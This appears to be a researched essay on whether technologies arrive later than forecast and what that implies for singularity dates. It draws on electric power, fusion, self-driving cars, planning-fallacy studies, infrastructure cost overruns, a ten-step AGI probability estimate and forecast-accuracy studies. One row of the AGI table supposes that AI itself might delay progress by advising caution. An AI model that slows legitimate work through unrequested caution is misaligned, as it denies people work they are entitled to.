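# Do transformative technologies arrive later than forecast, and what would that mean for singularity dates?

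## What is being forecast and what counts as late

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to follow or predict, usually because machines have begun to improve machines. The best-known date for it is 2045, which Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer who works on AI at Google, published in 2005 and stood by in 2024. Many people discount such dates because they think large technologies arrive later than forecasters expect. They may be right to do so, but to say how late an event came, we first have to settle which event the forecaster meant, and the 2045 date could refer to at least three different events.

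### Three readings of 2045

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, based his singularity date on the computing power of machines, and AI Impacts reconstructed the arithmetic in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). In his estimate, all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. A thousand dollars will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s. The world will by then spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough to buy a billion times those amounts. The computers built in a single year would therefore match the computing power of all human brains in the early 2030s and exceed it a billionfold in the mid-2040s.

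Kurzweil puts the Singularity at the billionfold mark because he thinks the events of the early 2030s will not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts objects that he gives no clear reason why a billionfold excess would disrupt society but parity would not. This matters for scoring the forecast because the choice of threshold moves the date by more than ten years, even with the same assumptions about technology.

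Kurzweil's 2045 date is also a forecast about people. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he writes that in the 2030s we will connect the upper layers of the neocortex (the part of the brain that handles abstract thought) to computers in the cloud, and that by 2045 we will have extended our minds many millions of times over. He says this merger is what he means by the Singularity. *Three AI Futures*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, presents the merger as a softening of his 2005 book, which it describes as predicting that superintelligent machines will replace humanity. This is a misreading, because the first chapter of the 2005 book already calls the Singularity the culmination of a merger between our biological thinking and our technology. The mistake is easy to make because Kurzweil calculates the date from dollars and calculations per second, and we can't predict from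 the amount of computing in the world when surgeons will be able to connect a computer to the cortex.

The meaning closest to everyday use concerns society. The 2005 book defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. A timeline of Kurzweil's forecasts in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, gives 2045 as the year when people without enhancement can no longer follow technical progress. Kurzweil described it to BBC Science Focus, in *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, as the point "where we no longer have control of AI". Losing track of progress and losing control of machines may also be different events.

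Kurzweil sees this as one process. He told WNYC Studios that by 2045 we will have multiplied the intelligence of the whole "human/machine civilization" a billionfold, a forecast that covers the machines, the people and the transformation together. But one part could happen without the others. Factories might produce the computers on schedule while brain interfaces remain a treatment for paralysis, or machines working alone might speed up research beyond anyone's ability to follow it, without any merger. In either case, the 2045 date would be right for one event and wrong for another.

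### What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil each put a date on

I. J. Good, a British statistician, set out the central argument before Kurzweil did, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He gave no separate date for the explosion that would follow.

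Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity" and said that without it we would only get "a glut of technical riches". He listed four ways superhuman intelligence might come about: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

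Two of Vinge's four routes involve amplifying the human mind, which he thought was very likely an easier route than pure AI. So the merger that Kurzweil places at the end of the transition could, in Vinge's account, start it. Vinge also expected the consequences to follow very quickly, and he wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. By 2005 he allowed for a slower transition. His notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* distinguish a hard takeoff from a soft one, in which the transition lasts for years and people may dispute exactly when it began and ended. That dispute has already started. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that we are now in the singularity, nineteen years ahead of Kurzweil's date.

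Kurzweil expects a long gap between human-level AI and the Singularity, whereas Vinge in 1993 expected almost none. Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 a computer will pass a strict Turing test, in which judges cannot tell its written conversation from a person's. That is roughly his date for human-level AI, meaning an AI system that matches people across nearly all mental tasks. He adds that a machine able to pass would far exceed the best humans in most fields, which is close to the event Vinge was dating. He expects the Singularity sixteen years later, in 2045. Vinge's 2030 and Kurzweil's 2045 are therefore dates for different events, so they do not contradict each other and averaging them would not give a meaningful date.

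### Four dates for one technology

Any major technology, not just AI, has at least four dates that someone could reasonably call its arrival: the first demonstration, the first reliable product, wide use, and a large effect on the economy. For electric power, these dates span almost a century.

If a forecaster in 1822 had predicted that electric power would arrive in 1882, the *forecast horizon*, the number of years between the making of a forecast and the date it names, would be sixty years. The *signed timing error* is the year the event happened minus the year forecast, so it is positive if the event came later than forecast and negative if it came sooner.

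| Meaning of "arrival" | Event | Year | Signed timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Michael Faraday draws a steady current from a copper disc turning between the poles of a magnet | 1831 | −51 |
| Reliable product | Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station begins to supply customers in lower Manhattan | 1882 | 0 |
| Wide use | Electric motors supply about half of the mechanical power in American factories | about 1920 | about +38 |
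| Large economic effect | Productivity in American manufacturing grows unusually fast | 1920s, taking 1925 | about +43 |

The same forecast date can be half a century too late, exactly right, or about four decades too early, depending on what counts as arrival. Even "wide use" is ambiguous. About half of American homes had electricity by the mid-1920s, but ten years later only about one American farm in ten did.

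A fair score compares a forecast date with the date of the event the forecaster had in mind. Critics and defenders of forecasts can both easily substitute a different event, perhaps without noticing. A critic who checks forecasts of a first demonstration against the date of wide use will find that technologies run late almost every time, because wide use comes after demonstration however skilled the forecaster is. The interval between invention and wide use, called the adoption lag, can be long. A defender can count a laboratory prototype as fulfilling a forecast about daily life.

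Good and Vinge both forecast something like a first demonstration. One machine in one laboratory would fulfil Good's forecast, and one superhuman mind of any kind would fulfil Vinge's. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is of the same type. His forecast for 2045 is much closer to one of wide use and large effect, since a merger that only a few hundred patients had undergone would hardly transform human life. Evidence that inventions come late bears most directly on Good's and Vinge's forecasts and on Kurzweil's for 2029, while evidence that societies absorb inventions slowly bears on his forecast for 2045.

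### When lateness is systematic

Any forecasting method will produce some dates that are too early and some that are too late, so examples of technologies that arrived later or earlier than forecast prove little. The belief that forecasts name too early a date concerns *systematic* error, meaning error in one direction that persists across many forecasts and shows up in their mean or median. A wide spread of errors is a different problem and needs a different remedy.

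Suppose three invented forecasters have each made five forecasts. Anna's signed errors are −20, −8, 0, +9 and +19 years. She is often badly wrong, but her mean and median errors are both zero, so moving her next date later would not improve it on average. She should give a wider range instead. Ben's errors are +6, +8, +9, +11 and +16, with a mean of +10 and a median of +9, so adding about a decade to his next date looks sensible. Clara's errors are −4, −2, 0, +1 and +55. Her mean is also +10, but her median is zero, and adding ten years to all her forecasts would make the four good ones worse to correct for a single large miss.

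The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. If we ignore the plus and minus signs and average the sizes, Anna misses by 11.2 years and Ben by 10, so the two look alike although only Ben is biased. A study that reports only the size of forecasting errors therefore cannot show whether technologies come late. Many forecasts of a single event cannot show this either. If a hundred people name 2045 and the event does not happen by then, that is one failure, and it is little evidence of how the same people would do on other technologies. Overdue forecasts are also hard to score, because their errors keep growing until the event happens.

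Many modern forecasts give a median date, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. If the forecaster's probabilities are sound, the event will miss that date half the time, so a single miss doesn't show that the forecast was bad. For ten unrelated technologies, a forecaster with sound probabilities has about a 17% chance of seeing seven or more miss their median dates. For a hundred, the chance of seventy or more misses is about 1 in 25,000, so that result would be much harder to attribute to chance.

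Even sound median forecasts can produce a positive mean error. An event with a median date twenty years away can come at most twenty years early, but any number of years late. If the chance of the event is the same every year, a median wait of 20 years implies a mean wait of 20/ln 2, or about 29 years. A forecaster who reported correct medians would then show an average error of about +9 years despite having no bias. A better test for median dates is whether half of the events come after them, or equivalently whether the median error is zero.

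The singularity forecasts differ in how they express uncertainty. Good called his "more probable than not", which means only that he put the chance above one half. If he meant 55%, the failure of his date counts only slightly against his judgement. Vinge said he would be surprised by a date before 2005 or after 2030, but he didn't say how unlikely he thought that was. Kurzweil gave a single year, 2045.

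### Amara's law, and three views of the record

People who expect technologies to run late often cite Amara's law, that we overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. The adage dates from 1978 and comes from Roy Amara, a president of the Institute for the Future, an American forecasting organisation. Its first half sounds like a warning that forecast dates are too early. But the law compares the size of a technology's effect at a given time with the size people expected, so turning it into a claim about dates takes a further step.

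Suppose people expect a technology's effect to grow by 5 units a year, but it actually reaches t²/4 units after t years. The effect is smaller than expected for the first twenty years and larger after that, which fits Amara's law. People expect 25 units in year 5 and get them in year 10, five years late. They expect 400 units in year 80 and get them in year 40, forty years early. In this example, effects under 100 units arrive late and larger ones arrive early, and a singularity is a very large effect by any definition. If Amara's law is a reason to move the 2045 date at all, it could as easily be a reason to move it earlier as later.

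That would rely too heavily on an adage, however. Amara didn't specify how many years the short run lasts, so the law can't be used to tell whether a date falls in the short run or the long run. It also concerns the effects of a technology that already exists, whereas Good and Vinge were trying to forecast how long engineers would need to produce a first working example.

Whether arrival dates are biased therefore has to be judged from the record of past forecasts, and people who have examined it hold three views. One is that forecasts usually name too early a date, so signed timing errors are positive on the whole and a prudent reader moves every date later. Another is that forecasts miss widely in both directions, so a date like 2045 needs a wider range around it more than it needs a shift. The third, which Kurzweil defends, is that forecasters assume steady progress where progress is exponential,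 and so name too late a date for the technologies that improve fastest.

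## The case that technologies usually arrive later than forecast

People who think technologies usually arrive later than forecast often cite famous failures, such as fusion power or the thinking machines researchers promised in the 1950s and 1960s. Lists of forecasts that someone later checked one by one are better evidence.

### The hundred innovations of 1967

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the century ended. Once the deadline had passed, Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities independently mark each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant that the innovation might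 still happen, and a 5 meant that the expert wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower.

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a review for the American funder Open Philanthropy, reports that about 45% of the forecasts passed. The panel gave its best marks to forecasts such as cheap high-capacity communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of its worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50%.

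Whether 45% is a bad score depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, and Muehlhauser thinks they meant that 90–95 of the hundred innovations would arrive by 2000. His evidence is that the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would have bet at even odds, give or take a factor of five. Those odds equal chances of about 17% to 83%, so they must have given each innovation on the main list a chance above 83%.

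Because the whole list has a single deadline, we can't calculate how early or late any one item was, but we can roughly estimate the typical delay. Suppose an innovation has the same chance of arriving every year. A 90% chance of arriving within 33 years then implies a median wait of about 10 years, while a 45% chance implies about 38 years. On this assumption, Kahn and Wiener expected the typical innovation around 1977 and it came around 2005. For computers and communication, the 80% success rate implies a median wait of about 14 years, so the typical delay is four years rather than 28. Real innovations don't arrive at a constant rate and some of the hundred will never arrive, so these figures only illustrate how large the overconfidence was.

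The test is also biased towards finding late arrivals, because a fixed deadline can show that an innovation came late but not that it came early. If Kahn and Wiener privately expected something in 1995 and it arrived in 1970, the panel would still have marked it as a success. The failures include both late innovations and abandoned ideas, and some forecasts, such as new techniques for keeping fit, were too vague to judge. Fye, Mullins and their colleagues later collected both a forecast date and an arrival date for each item in a different set of forecasts.

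An older review, Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), covers forecasts that had much longer to come true. It compared Americans' predictions from those years with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, even though the most recent were already 36 years old. Specific expertise made no difference to accuracy, and general technical expertise made little. Forecasts of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself, which is a bad sign for a singularity date like 2045, since it is a forecast of a transformation of human life.

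However, Wise found no significant difference between how often predictions of change and predictions of no change came true. If forecasters were simply too eager, the predictions of no change should have come true more often.

### Fusion power

Fusion power would come from joining light atomic nuclei, the process that heats the sun. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades, or by 1975.

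The size of Bhabha's error depends on what counts as controlled release. The Joint European Torus, an experimental reactor in England, briefly produced more than a megawatt of fusion power in 1991, sixteen years late. In December 2022, 47 years late, the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel. If he meant a practical source of electricity, which is what his audience hoped for, the forecast is still unfulfilled in late 2026, more than 51 years late.

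Later dates also slipped, including some set by people who knew far more about the engineering. In 1980 the United States Congress passed a law setting a goal of a demonstration fusion plant around 2000. The 2016 schedule for ITER, the international reactor under construction in southern France, set 2025 as the date for first plasma (the hot gas in which fusion takes place). In 2024 its managers proposed starting research operations in 2034 instead.

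Defenders of the 1980 date can reply that it assumed a large increase in funding, which Congress never provided. This is a fair excuse for the engineers, but anyone predicting when fusion power will arrive has to forecast the funding as well as the physics. Dates that depend on new funding will be too early on average if the funding sometimes fails to arrive.

### Self-driving cars

The forecasts for self-driving cars gave much nearer dates than those for fusion, and they came from the heads of the companies that planned to build the cars. In August 2016 Ford promised to put cars without steering wheels into a ride-hailing service by 2021. The cars would be "level 4", which means that nobody has to be ready to take over, though the car may be limited to certain areas or weather. Two months later Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New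 York by the end of 2017. Tesla missed that date, and Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and founded several robot companies, keeps a chart of twenty such predictions by executives, which he dates to 2017. Eighteen of them were for 2025 or earlier. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that none of the twenty had come true. He doesn't say how he chose them, so they aren't a random sample, but they include many of the industry's prominent promises.

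Some driverless taxis exist. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, operated in five American cities by the end of 2025 and planned to double that number in 2026. According to Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, it had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco in August 2026. Amazon's Zoox runs a much smaller service. General Motors shut down Cruise, an early leader, in December 2024, about a year after suspending it over safety problems. In July 2026, Brooks wrote that Tesla's taxis still had a person on board or in a car following behind.

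Brooks doesn't accept that even Waymo's cars are level 4, because they send requests for help to remote staff when their software can't decide what to do. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars stopped at dark traffic lights until staff could confirm what they should do. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind and the cars blocked junctions.

The forecasts for 2021 look reasonable if a first public service counts as arrival, since Waymo opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, before most of the promised dates. But the executives had promised their own companies' cars, generally for sale or in commercial service at scale. If arrival means ordinary use, the technology is at least five years later than those forecasts.

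Brooks thinks people name dates that are too early mainly because they confuse these stages. In his account, a new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs another twenty years or more to spread, and hardware needs longer. Technologies that reshaped the economy did so after more than fifty years of use at scale, so someone who expects the economic effect to follow a demonstration at the same speed will be wrong by decades. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and nearly forty years later he was still waiting for such cars to become common.

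### Brooks's own predictions

Brooks tested his view by publishing dated predictions. In Brooks (2018), *My Dated Predictions*, he wrote that people tend to underestimate how long adoption takes after a proof of concept. His forecasts cover self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. Some give a year by which an event will happen, others give a year before which it will not, and a few are marked "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. He promised to score them every January until 2050.

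After eight years he thinks his predictions have held up well but were a little too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 thought he was a pessimist. He had said that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and enthusiasts objected that this was far too late. In 2025 the share was below 8.5%. He had also expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, but both companies in the business had stopped flying passengers by early that year. He was trying to correct for lateness and still named dates that were too early, which suggests that the bias is hard to remove.

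However, Brooks's record is weaker evidence than his scores suggest, because most of his forecasts can't be proved wrong by an event arriving late. Of the eighteen forecasts in his table on cars, only one names a latest year. A forecast of "no earlier than 2027" remains correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2090 or never. He recognized this problem and wrote in Brooks (2020), *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, that he might eventually mark such forecasts as too optimistic if years passed without the event.

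Brooks has also been generous to himself about an event that seems to have come early. In 2018 he wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date, but he declined to count it because people help the cars remotely. Yet in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in July 2026, he agreed to count taxis with remote helpers towards another forecast, that fifty cities would not have them before 2028. That forecast looks safe whether or not such taxis count, whereas counting them towards the first would have made it wrong by eight years.

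Spaceflight surprised Brooks in the same direction. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when he wrote his forecasts, and 582 times by January 2026. He had made no forecast about its launch rate, but he admits that he didn't expect such growth.

### How people misjudge their own work

Psychologists have a well-tested explanation for why people finish their own work later than they forecast. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term *planning fallacy* for the belief that one's own project will go to plan, even when one knows that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 Canadian students who were finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished during the study had expected to need 33.9 days on average and took 55.5.

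| Task and forecast | Days predicted | Days taken | Share finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis, student's best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Thesis, if everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 | 55.5 | 49% |
| Other academic projects | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Projects outside university, such as mending a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| Computer assignment, student's own forecast | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |
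| Computer assignment, other people's forecast | 8.5 | 6.8 | 68% |

Even when students predicted a finish date by imagining the worst, they met it only about half the time. Students also believed their predictions, since those with other academic projects said they were 74% certain of finishing by their predicted date, but only 37% did.

In another experiment, the researchers had students think aloud while they made a forecast. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% were about what might go wrong, and 7% were about how similar work had gone before. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people forecast from the details of the case in front of them and ignore the record of similar cases. They called reasoning from the details the internal perspective and reasoning from the record the external perspective. Later writers call them the *inside view* and the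 *outside view*.

*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) retells how a team that included Kahneman underestimated the length of its own project. The team was writing a curriculum for a new school subject in Israel, and its members estimated that they needed 18 to 30 more months. When asked how similar teams had fared, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate but hadn't used it. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

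When Buehler and his colleagues had students work out a finishing date from their own previous projects and describe how they might finish that late, the optimistic bias disappeared. But the forecasts were no more accurate on average, because some students now expected to take longer than they did. Moving a set of forecast dates later can likewise remove a bias without making any single date more reliable.

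### What promoters gain from an early date

When money depends on a forecast, honest optimism may not be the main cause of the error. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish expert on planning large projects, compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. Nine out of ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads. The cost estimates had not improved in 70 years. Rail lines also attracted only about half the passengers predicted.

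Flyvbjerg uses that last result to argue that optimism is not the primary cause. If professionals were making honest mistakes, he reasons, they would learn from them and their estimates would improve over the decades. He prefers the explanation that planners misstate the figures on purpose, because a project that looks cheap and popular is more likely to win approval.

Interviews support him. A British planner said that people in his position often know the budget is too low but find it hard to tell politicians, since high costs reduce the chance of national funding. In the United States, the planning researcher Martin Wachs spoke to a woman who had estimated that a tram extension would carry two to three thousand passengers a day. An elected official told her to make it twelve to fifteen thousand, the number he thought he needed for a federal grant. When she refused, he asked her superior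 to give the job to someone else.

The interviews are good evidence that planners sometimes lie under pressure, but the argument from learning is less convincing. Buehler and colleagues found that students blamed their missed dates on outside, temporary and unusual causes, so each failure seemed irrelevant to the next forecast. Professionals may do the same. A railway planner might also wait ten years to learn how a forecast turned out, and by then someone else could have the job. Deliberate misstatement and sincere optimism can both persist in a profession for 70 years, and Flyvbjerg's figures cannot be used to tell them apart.

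His figures are also about money and passengers, not dates. He says large cost overruns typically cause delays because planners need time to find more money, but he gives no average delay that we could apply to a technology forecast.

Still, the same incentive is easy to find in technology. Car executives who promised self-driving taxis were competing for investors and engineers, and a company that named 2035 when its rivals named 2021 would have seemed to be behind. Brooks reports that the head of a humanoid robot company expects the robots to be in 10% of American homes by 2030. An incentive can also push dates later: a contractor who must pay a penalty for every month of delay will ask for a generous deadline. The effect depends on what the forecaster stands to gain, and a writer such as Vinge didn't need anyone to approve a budget when he named 2030.

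### When everything has to be ready

A forecast can also be too early because the technology depends on several things happening. Suppose it has three independent requirements, each with a 50% chance of being met by 2045. A forecaster who sees that 2045 is a reasonable median date for each requirement may name 2045 for the technology too, but the chance that all three are met by then is only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

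This can cause a long delay. If each of the three requirements has a constant yearly chance of being met, with a median wait of 20 years, the median wait for all three is about 45 years. Paul Allen's "complexity brake" is the idea that scientific problems such as understanding the brain get harder as people make progress on them. It would add requirements as the work goes on.

The calculation depends heavily on the requirements being independent. Suppose instead that progress will be either fast or slow, with equal probability, and that each requirement has an 80% chance of being met if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the requirements now tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance of meeting all three rises to 26%. If they always succeeded or failed together, it would be 50%, and the forecaster who named 2045 would be right.

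Alternative routes tend to make a technology arrive sooner, whereas extra requirements delay it. If any one of three independent routes would be enough, and each has a 50% chance of success by 2045, the chance that at least one succeeds by then is 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). With the same constant yearly chances as before, the median wait for the first success is less than seven years.

This argument counts more heavily against some singularity forecasts than others. Vinge's forecast needed only one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence to work. Kurzweil's 2045 date requires human-level AI, a safe connection between the cortex and computers, and enough people willing to use it. These requirements aren't independent, because better AI might speed up work on brain interfaces, but success in AI wouldn't guarantee that surgeons and patients are ready by the same year.

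### Ten steps to transformative AGI

The most thorough attempt to apply this argument to AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already in use at scale. They split the event into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the previous ones had succeeded.

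| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the steps above | Probability of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
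| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

Most of the reduction comes from the technical steps. Even without the five ways progress might be derailed, the result is only about 1%. The hardest single step is the running cost, which depends on how much computation a human brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put this at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. Kurzweil's figure for all living brains implies about 10¹⁶ for each, which is at least ten thousand times lower. Someone who accepted Kurzweil's figure would consider cheap AGI far more likely. But even if that step were certain, the probabilities of the other nine would multiply to only 2.5%.

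Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework with ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds". The ten would have to average about 93% for the combined probability to reach 50%, and few people would put 93% on anything so uncertain. Nate Silver, an American election forecaster, ran into this problem in August 2015 when he divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year, which doesn't by itself prove that 2% was wrong. But a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the fifth should be higher than 50%.

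The same objection can be made to the ten steps, although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated it. Multiplying the probabilities is correct even for correlated steps, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. They say that theirs are conditional in this way. For example, they assume that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than we do today. They also assume that war and regulation would be more likely in such a world, which lowers the overall probability.

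It is hard to imagine fully the conditions that each step assumes. The fifth step assumes that, before 2043, people have already found the algorithms, taught machines to learn faster than people, made them cheaper than a $25-an-hour worker and mass-produced capable robots. Machines that cheap may not need many chips, and the robots could help build the factories, so a 46% chance of producing enough chips and electricity seems low. The later steps also depend on timing, because a war in 2041 cannot prevent something that was finished in 2036.

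The other objection is that the list may leave out alternative routes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that they kept the steps general and did not assume any particular algorithm. This answer works better for some steps than for others. Robots are necessary only because the definition includes physical work, and AI that did all office and laboratory work, but not trades such as plumbing, could still change the world a great deal. They acknowledge that their definition is demanding and that even a superhuman AGI would not meet it if it were expensive. Good's ultraintelligent machine or Vinge's superhuman mind could therefore exist in 2040 without making their estimate wrong. The estimate applies to dates for wide use and large economic effect, and much less to dates for a first machine.

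A person can find every step fairly likely and still arrive at a probability far below the one they would have given the whole. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say this happened to them. Their low figure is itself a forecast, so it does not show that AI forecasts have been too early.

### From one's own projects to other people's technology

Most people who forecast a singularity are not planning to build it, so it matters whether outsiders make the same mistakes as planners. The last row of the table on students suggests that they don't. Buehler and colleagues showed 123 other students the details of someone's computer assignment, including when that person expected to finish. The outsiders thought more about past delays and possible problems, and they overestimated the time needed. They predicted 8.5 days on average, while the students doing the work had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8.

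The essay *Planning Fallacy*, on a website about rational thinking, recommends asking experienced outsiders because they are often much more accurate than planners. The experiment only partly supports this advice. Its outsiders were less optimistic than the planners, but their average error was no smaller. However, they were other students rather than experts, and the task was small and familiar.

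The planning fallacy therefore applies most directly to insiders, such as the head of an AI laboratory who says when its next system will be ready. Such insiders may also have an incentive to name an early date. Good and Vinge were describing machines that others might build, so the student experiments give no reason to expect their dates to be too early, and even a slight reason to expect them to be too late.

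But those outsiders all knew the deadline, and most also saw how long the person had taken over similar work. Nobody has that information about a new technology such as a machine more intelligent than people, so an outsider has to imagine how the work will unfold, which is how planners go wrong. Kahn and Wiener were outsiders to nearly everything on their list, and they were still far too confident that it would all arrive by 2000.

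Flyvbjerg advises planners to find a group of similar past projects and adjust the new forecast by the forecasting errors in that group. For British railways, he calculates that planners should add 40% to a cost estimate to have an even chance of staying within it, and 68% to cut the risk of an overrun to 10%. To apply this method to the singularity, we would first have to choose the group. If we use all 100 of Kahn and Wiener's innovations, fewer than half arrived in time. If we use only those in computers and communication, about four-fifths arrived in time, and the case for a later date is much weaker. A merger of brains and computers would fall partly under medicine, where the record is worse.

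## The case that forecasts miss in both directions

Albright's check of Kahn and Wiener's list could reveal late arrivals but not early ones. Other researchers compared each event's actual date with its forecast date and found events came early about as often as late.

### Studies that compared both dates

The main evidence began as work for the United States Department of Defense, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. Analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, collected published technology forecasts and checked whether and when each predicted event happened. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) concluded from this work that forecasters overestimate how long an event will take as often as they underestimate it.

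According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the original project covered 310 forecasts with known outcomes. A 2012 extension drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. The analysts considered 2,092 specific enough to assess and established the outcomes of 1,055 of those, about half.

The analysts counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon before or after the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has a horizon of ten years, so it succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. Under the same rule, Kurzweil's 2005 forecast for 2045 would succeed if the Singularity came between 2033 and 2057.

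Longer forecasts did much worse, even though the rule allows them larger errors. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that 38–39% of the forecasts in Fye's study succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at eleven years or more. Fye and her colleagues also excluded forecasts for more than twenty years ahead as outliers. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil were looking 35 to 40 years ahead when they named 2000, 2030 and 2045, so the finding of balanced errors comes from much shorter forecasts than theirs.

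### Forecasts for ten years or more ahead

Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up study to fill this gap, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). It examined 16 documents that forecast at least ten years ahead, including Kahn and Wiener's book, a 1964 survey of experts by the RAND Corporation, *The Limits to Growth* and several reports by NASA and the United Nations. The documents yielded 761 forecasts clear enough to assess, and the analysts established the outcome of 435. Only 128 of those are about technology. The rest concern population, the economy, energy, natural resources and the environment.

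Mullins again concluded that long-term forecasts are as likely to give a date that is too early as one that is too late. The averages support this for every common method except expert opinion.

| Forecasting method | Events with a known date | Mean signed error, years | Median signed error, years | Mean size of error, years | Forecasts with no event date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends in numerical data | 52 | +0.6 | +1.75 | 5.4 | 33% |
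| Trends described in words | 25 | −0.4 | 0 | 7.3 | 31% |
| Games and scenarios | 64 | −0.8 | 0 | 6.7 | 50% |
| Mathematical models | 63 | −1.4 | 0 | 5.0 | 41% |
| Expert opinion | 19 | −6.3 | −6 | 10.1 | 67% |

The table leaves out two methods with only 13 dated events between them. If we include them and weight each method by its number of events, the errors average about −1 year when signed and about six years in size. Like the misses of Anna, the invented forecaster, these errors were large but mostly cancelled out. Adding a decade to every forecast would have made them less accurate overall.

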